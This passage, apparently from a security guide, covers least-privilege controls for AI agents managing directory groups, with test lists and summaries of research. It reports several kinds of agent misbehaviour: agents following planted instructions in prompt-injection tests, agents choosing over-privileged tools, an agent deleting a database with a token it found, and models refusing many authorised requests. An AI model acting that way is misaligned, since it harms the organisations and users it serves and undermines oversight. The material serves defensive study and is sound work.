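| High-risk tools an attacker could reach from the worst starting point | 100% | 15.9% |
| Injection tests in which the agent carried out a high-risk action | 58.2% | 6.1% |

Agents lost very little ability to do their work, which suggests that most of the tools had been unnecessary. The results were weaker on the benchmark with the most tools, where agents completed 71.3% of tasks. In 6.8% of sessions, PRISM could not identify the right role for the task and prompted the user to confirm extra tools.

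Most of the injection attacks that still succeeded were in tasks that needed to change something, as the removal job does. PRISM could identify that the agent doesn't need to delete groups, but it can only grant or withhold the tool for removing members, not limit it to Ana. All the trials were run in simulations, and Luo and colleagues expect more confirmations when an agent starts getting new kinds of work.

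| Method | Where the limit comes from | Can it allow Ana's removal and no other? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow service | Operations that a developer wrote | Yes |
| Rich authorization request | Details that a user approves | Yes, if the directory supports it |
| PAuth | The wording of the signed task | Yes, if the directory or a trusted program in front of it uses PAuth |
| MiniScope | A calculation from the agent's plan, which a user approves | No |
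| PRISM | Trials with some tools removed | No |

### What the extra precision costs

Tighter limits mean people have to answer more confirmation prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. At 20 requests a day, that's about four to twelve prompts, enough for people to start approving them out of habit.

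Broader approvals reduce the number of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which lets a user approve a reusable boundary, such as a kind of data and where it may go, and prompts again only when a call crosses it. ConLeash missed 13 of 291 crossings in 50 recorded sessions, so it isn't a substitute for a hard limit on removals.

Making the system more cautious doesn't solve this either. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports a study in which leading models, asked to work out the permissions for a job, left out some that it needed and included others that it didn't, so a single credential can have both faults.

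A narrow service needs very few approvals once somebody has agreed its operations, but it needs a developer to update it when Microsoft changes a request, replace its secret and notice when it stops working. Small faults can also matter a great deal. In the experiment by Millstone and colleagues, the simulated backend sometimes failed to interpret the narrowed searches, and in 65 trials it searched too widely. Leaving out all the affected trials hardly changed the results, but a company might not notice such a fault for months.

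For the nightly count in Entra, the custom role on an administrative unit is enough for most companies. It exposes 40 identifiers and doesn't require the company to maintain another program. The service makes more sense for removals, because it can limit the agent to removing one person, while the directory permission would let it remove the whole group.

### When a short-lived permission is enough

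With temporary elevation, the agent gets an ordinary permission or role for a short time and then loses it. This helps because, as Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons.

But elevation limits only how long the agent can act. An agent that holds Group.ReadWrite.All for ten minutes could still delete the All-Staff group in its first call.

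Temporary elevation is enough when the role is already confined to the right group, the worst mistake is tolerable and the work is rare. For example, if a quarterly review of Finance-Reports takes an hour, the agent holds the role for four hours a year and can't change the group the rest of the time. Temporary elevation helps much less with a job that runs every night. Planted instructions usually reach an agent in the material it reads for the job, while it has the extra rights.

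The agent shouldn't decide for itself when it needs a per-task permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. The paper proposes letting an agent's authority change, but making more consequential changes harder.

Automating the elevation can create a bigger risk than the one it removes. A program that assigns Entra roles through Graph may need RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory, a permission that can be used to take control of the whole organisation. If there are only four reviews a year, an administrator can assign the role by hand each time. Alternatively, an owner of Finance-Reports can make the agent a second owner for an hour, then check that it hasn't added any other owners.

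Somebody also has to check that the agent's rights end. *CreepScope* (2026), a paper on authorisation that remains after an agent has used it, points out that checking each call isn't the same as enforcing least privilege over a credential's whole life. The agent may still hold a working token when its role ends, so the company should keep attempting a harmless change with the agent's credential until Entra refuses it.

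## Testing the limits and watching how agents behave within them

Suppose the invented company has given its agent the custom role on an administrative unit that contains only Finance-Reports. This is meant to let the agent read and change the members of that group and do nothing else. Before the agent starts work, the company should check this by sending real requests with the agent's own credential. It shouldn't use an administrator's account, because that account's roles can allow requests that would fail for the agent.

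### The calls to try

The tester needs three disposable objects: an account called Test-User, a group called Test-Inside that is temporarily added to the unit, and a group called Test-Outside that stays out of it. Testing with a real group such as All-Staff is risky because a request to delete it would succeed if the limit were missing.

The middle column below lists the responses to expect from Entra. The last column is for an agent that has no directory credential and can only call the counting service.

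| Call | Agent with the custom role | Agent behind the counting service |
|---|---|---|
| Count the members of Finance-Reports | 40 | 40 |
| List the members of Finance-Reports | 40 identifiers | Refusal |
| Add Test-User to Test-Inside, then remove it | Success both times | Refusal |
| Count the members of All-Staff | 403 | Refusal |
| Add Test-User to Test-Outside | 403 | Refusal |
| Make Test-User an owner of Test-Inside | 403 | Refusal |
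| Delete Test-Inside | 403 | Refusal |
| Assign an application to Test-Inside | 403 | Refusal |
| Grant the agent another permission, such as User.ReadBasic.All | 403 | Refusal |

The custom role includes the right to read members, so listing them should fail only for the agent behind the service. The count of All-Staff deserves particular attention because, in one published test, an app with the broader Groups Administrator role over one unit could read groups outside it.

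The tester should record the HTTP status code of each failed request. Microsoft defines 403 as denied access, 401 as missing or invalid authentication, and 400 as a malformed request. If a script records only whether a call failed, the tester can't tell an expired token or a typing error from a working limit. Even a 403 can have another cause, such as a missing licence, according to Microsoft. An administrator should therefore also send each request that the agent is forbidden to make. If the request works for the administrator and fails for the agent, the agent's rights are the most likely reason.

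A service that removes one named member needs its own tests. The tester can create a request to remove Test-User and send its number twice, then send a second request's number after that request has expired, and a third request's number with the travel agent's token. Only the first of these four calls should work.

The same list of tests works for Okta, with the resource set in place of the unit. In Google Workspace, an agent with its own groups role can count the members of All-Staff and change Test-Outside, because the role covers all 800 groups. The company should still run those two tests and record the results as known gaps.

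It's worth running the whole list again the next day with a newly issued token, because one practitioner had to remove an old role several times before it stopped working.

### What the token doesn't show

Reading the token can miss some of the agent's access, though it looks like a quicker check. The token lists the agent's Graph permissions, but an agent that owns Finance-Reports can change that group's members without any. A role on a unit can also take effect through the directory's own records, and an agent identity can inherit permissions from its blueprint. A reviewer who sees a short list in the token could easily underestimate what the agent can do.

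The opposite mistake is possible too. Microsoft's guide to the error Authorization_RequestDenied uses the example of disabling a user, and says this requires a suitable Entra role as well as the Graph permission. The target can also matter. Microsoft's *Authorization_RequestDenied error when you try to change a password using Graph API* describes password changes that fail because the target user is an administrator.

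Testing one credential also doesn't reveal what other credentials the agent can reach. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* distinguishes the authority an organisation has issued from everything the agent can cause, including by using tokens that its tools have kept. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with a token it found in an unrelated file. The tester should also search the agent's files and settings for secrets, and run the list with any they find.

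### Removing what the agent doesn't use

Agents tend to accumulate rights. The invented company's agent may still hold GroupMember.Read.All from its first job, in which case the count of All-Staff returns 5,000 instead of a 403. A review every quarter can catch this:

1. List everything the agent holds: Graph permissions, roles and where they apply, ownerships, and anything it inherits.
2. From the logs, list the operations it performed over a period that includes its rarest job.
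3. For each right, work out which of those operations would fail without it.
4. Remove the rights for which the answer is "none", and run the test list again.

The third step is better than checking which permissions the agent used, because two permissions can cover the same call. Suppose the logs show 90 nightly counts and 30 membership changes, all in Finance-Reports. The custom role covers all 120 operations, so GroupMember.Read.All can be removed even though it also covers the counts.

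Unused rights seem to be very common. The paper on elastic least privilege cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud systems, in which identities used 1% of their permissions. It also cautions that regular use shows a right is needed, but not that it is safe to hold permanently. Temporary elevation may be enough for occasional work. *Lingering Authority* (2026) applies the same idea within a single task, withdrawing a coding agent's access to a file when the step that needed it ends.

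The comparison depends on complete logs. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 84% said they had visibility into how AI accesses their systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Some excess rights will have to stay for a while because another job depends on them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) suggests treating an agent's excess authority like a software vulnerability, with a record and an owner. The record stays open until somebody narrows the authority, adds a missing control, accepts the risk or verifies that the problem has gone. For GroupMember.Read.All, verification means checking that a request to count the members of All-Staff returns 403.

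The company should rerun the tests after any change to the agent's rights, its blueprint or the contents of the unit. A monthly run also makes sense, because vendors can change a permission without the company doing anything. The read-only calls can run every night.

### Rehearsing the shutdown

To rehearse a shutdown, an administrator withdraws the agent's rights and notes the time, while a colleague sends the count request every minute with the agent's existing token. The time from the withdrawal to the first refusal is the delay to plan for. The colleague should then try to get a new token, because the shutdown is incomplete if the agent's secret still works. In this test, a 401 response is an acceptable refusal if the administrator has invalidated the token or the secret.

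The company can then use the measured delay to estimate how many people a mistake could affect. Requests already in progress may also finish under the old rights.

### Choosing between a weak tool and a strong one

The tests show what the agent can't do. Within those limits, its behaviour depends on the model and its instructions. A company might hope that a sensible agent with a broad credential would use only the few permissions it needs.

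*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test whether agents choose tools with more privileges than they need. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with more. Any of the six can do the job. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager and can either use the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

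Six of the 11 models chose a stronger tool over an ordinary one in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made this choice much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Similarly, if a directory agent's request to change the Finance-Reports group times out, the agent could delete and recreate the group if its permissions allow it.

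Instructing agents to prefer the least privilege helped, but less so as failures accumulated. Retraining worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%. General safety training didn't reliably reduce these choices. It made one Qwen model refuse far more harmful requests, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

All of this took place in a simulation with six tools and at most five turns. The ordinary tools were always good enough, whereas a real agent may have reason to doubt that its own are. Yang and colleagues say that larger sets of partly overlapping tools still need testing.

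*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models use skills, which are written instructions for how an agent should do a kind of job and what is off limits. In 600 cases covering email, online shopping and files, the models had to choose the least powerful skill that would answer a request, and they failed in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases. In another 1,543 cases, they were given the full text of a skill and had to choose tools that stayed within it, and they failed in 45.2% to 66.6% of cases.

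Wording made a large difference. When a broader tool required fewer details from the model, failures in the second part rose to between 75.0% and 97.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice, and that the limits must be enforced outside the model.

The failure rates probably overstate the danger. The second part counts any tool outside the reference set as excessive, even a weak one. The rates also include empty or unreadable answers, which made up 22.8% of GPT-5.4's cases. The models named tools but never ran them, and in the first part nobody told them to prefer low privilege.

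### Prompts that ask for restraint

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of prompting AI agents. It tested seven models on 720 requests in eight areas that involve private data, such as banking and health, with six tools available in each area. If a user asks for a bank balance, one call is enough, but an agent may also fetch the transaction history. The main measure is the number of tools the agent called divided by the number it needed, so 1.0 is ideal. Without special instructions, the models averaged about 1.7, with a range of 1.18 to 2.39.

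The researchers then tried five prompts. The second measure in the table is the share of necessary tools that the agent called, which shows whether restraint hindered the work.

| Prompt | Tools called per tool needed | Share of necessary tools called |
|---|---|---|
| List exactly the tools the task needs | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| State the limits, or ask for minimal access | 1.18 and 1.42 | 0.86 and 0.89 |
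| Restate the user's intention before acting | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Ask the user when in doubt | 1.09 | 0.74 |

Only the exact list reduced unnecessary calls without leaving out more of the necessary tools, and writing that list requires already knowing which tools are needed. When the list included extra tools, the models' unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. So if an approver adds a few spare permissions for convenience, the agent will probably use some of them.

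The benchmark makes asking the user look worse than it is, because it recorded a question as no call. It also defines "necessary" very literally. People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls considered 71.2% unwanted but welcomed 11.8%. The study checked only which tools the agent called, not whether the user got a correct answer.

### Agents that can read their own permissions

A company could also put the agent's permissions in its prompt and rely on it to respect them. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse in the other. The cases differ in either the list of permitted actions or who wrote the document that contains the request. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both cases right, so an agent that always refuses or always obeys scores zero.

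| What the model had to go on | Both right | Acted in both | Acted in neither | Acted only in the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither permissions nor authors | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| A permission list and verified authors | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| The same, with every forbidden call blocked | 62.9% | 0% | 37.1% | 0% |

With the information in the prompt, the models refused 86% of forbidden requests instead of 40%. They still failed to refuse about one in seven, which is far too many when a request could empty the All-Staff group. An attacker can also forge text in a prompt. In tests where a document contained a false permission or a false author label, the models followed it in 25 of 300 runs.

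Blocking forbidden calls prevents agents from carrying them out, but it can't make a model do permitted work. On average, the models failed 37% to 39% of authorised requests in every test condition, including the one with no permission list. Sometimes they refused because the material looked sensitive, and sometimes they misread the list.

The last row was calculated from earlier answers, so it doesn't show how agents would react to a refusal. The tools were simulated, and each case ran once. Some failures came from the five-turn limit. Excluding them raises the success rate on authorised requests from 62.9% to 66.7%.

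Newer models have the same two problems. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) used a similar paired design to test models on office work, including versions of GPT 6.2 and Gemini 4. The best of 11 set-ups passed 59.8% of pairs. The Gemini 4 versions opened protected records too early in about a third of the cases where the request wasn't allowed, while the GPT 6.2 versions refused 31.8% to 45.2% of legitimate requests. Zhao and Lin chose the 100 tasks partly because models found them hard, so models should do better on ordinary work.

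Across all the models, 78.3% of violations were reads that the agent made before checking whether it was allowed to. For example, an agent that opens the payroll group's member list without checking has committed a violation, even if it then correctly declines to share the list.

*DeputyBench* also contains the best evidence in favour of instructions. On 12 separate tasks, Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, but not what the results would be. The models' success rates, which had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%, rose to between 97.2% and 100%. Good instructions can therefore make an agent much more reliable. But someone who knows which checks a task needs can often also build them into a narrow service, where a planted email can't make the agent skip them.

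### A misled agent and a refused request

Most tests of prompt injection report only how often an attack succeeds. They don't distinguish between whether the agent fell for the attack and whether the system allowed its request. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates the two with a method called paired replay.

In each of 128 scenarios, an agent has an ordinary task involving files, calendars, mail or payments, and reads a text that contains a planted instruction. The experiment records the agent's next request, then submits it unchanged under four kinds of authorisation, resetting the simulated system each time. One is a broad token, while the other three allow only the actions and objects that the task needs, and two of those three add further protection. Because the request is identical, any difference in the result comes from the authorisation and not from variation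 in the model's behaviour.

Five small models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, about a third of all valid decisions. Of these, 1,649 succeeded with the broad token, but none did with the task-limited credentials. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, so their failure can't be attributed to the limits. Two additional protections, proof of who holds the token and a separate program for policy decisions, made no difference here because the basic limit had already blocked every request outside the tasks.

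Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should produce zero. The more informative result is that the models were misled just as easily with the limit as without it. The limit prevented the consequences without improving their judgement. It also refused none of the 2,463 tool requests that the tasks permitted.

The experiment used models much weaker than current leading ones, and a person had written the correct limits for every task in advance. It didn't check whether the agents finished their work correctly. Limiting an agent to certain actions and objects also can't stop it from misusing the access it has. In an earlier trial, an agent made a legitimate payment twice. Similarly, the custom role wouldn't stop an agent from following a planted instruction to remove Ana Ruiz from Finance-Reports.

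### What tight limits cost

Many companies put off setting limits because they fear making the agent less useful. In the survey that Zorz reports, only a quarter of respondents named defining an agent's permitted actions as one of their two main controls, which ranked it last among the controls. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". Companies plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but he says they rarely do.

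Surapani and colleagues argue that a least-privilege system should be judged by its wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks it stops. The measured loss of usefulness varies a lot. When Zhang and colleagues had models justify their planned calls and drop the ones they couldn't justify, exposure of private data fell by 43%, but the share of necessary tools they called also fell, from 94% to 89%. When PRISM removed unneeded tools, the share of tasks completed fell by only about one percentage point.

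This evidence suggests that limits hinder an agent very little when they fit the task. They hinder it much more when nobody can predict what the task will need, or when the model has to work out the limits for itself. A fixed limit suits the Finance-Reports agent because it does the same few operations every week. It is harder to set suitable limits for an agent that handles whatever arrives at the helpdesk.

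Elastic least privilege is a proposal for that harder case. The agent starts with a small set of rights and can borrow more, up to a maximum its owner sets. Borrowed rights expire, and the agent is charged for each minute it holds them. It sees the price in advance, so it has a reason to choose weaker rights and return them early.

The price rises with the power of the right and with the danger of the combination. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The system also tracks three risky properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send data out. If a session has k of these, then

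cost per minute = (sum of the weights of all borrowed rights) · 1 / (1 − k/3)

A session can never have all three. (Repeated requests raise the price further.)

In the paper's example, a coding agent has read public comments, so k = 1. Borrowing the right to read the code costs 1 · 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Borrowing the right to write as well raises k to 2 and the cost to 4 · 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first and borrows the right to write for only six minutes spends 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Borrowing both rights for 20 minutes would cost 240 units. When the agent's budget runs out, the system withdraws all borrowed rights, even if the agent ignored the prices.

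These figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. Like temporary elevation, the budget doesn't limit what an agent does while it holds a right, so the agent should either never be able to borrow the right to delete groups or need approval each time.

The proposal left open whether agents respond to prices at all. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this part of the idea on eight models, using the ToolPrivBench scenarios. They added a label to each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10, but enforced nothing. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most, were as follows:

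| What the model received | Stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Stronger tool at any point | Task completed | Task completed without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer low privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

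Labels alone mostly changed the order in which the model tried its tools. It tried the ordinary ones first, then used a stronger one even though retrying an ordinary one would have worked. Labels and the instruction together worked much better but lowered task completion by 5.6 points. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, didn't help any of the models.

The labels lowered the completion rate much more for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it began calling tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool in any condition, but completed only 19.9% of tasks without extra help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is a fairly good way for a directory agent to fail, because a person can retry the request and nobody has lost access.

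Parkinson and colleagues describe visible privilege as an easy addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it. Even with the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool in 39.3% of scenarios. If the invented company's agent could both remove members and delete groups, labelling deletion as dangerous would probably make the agent choose it less often. If its role didn't include deletion, any attempt to delete a group would return a 403 error.
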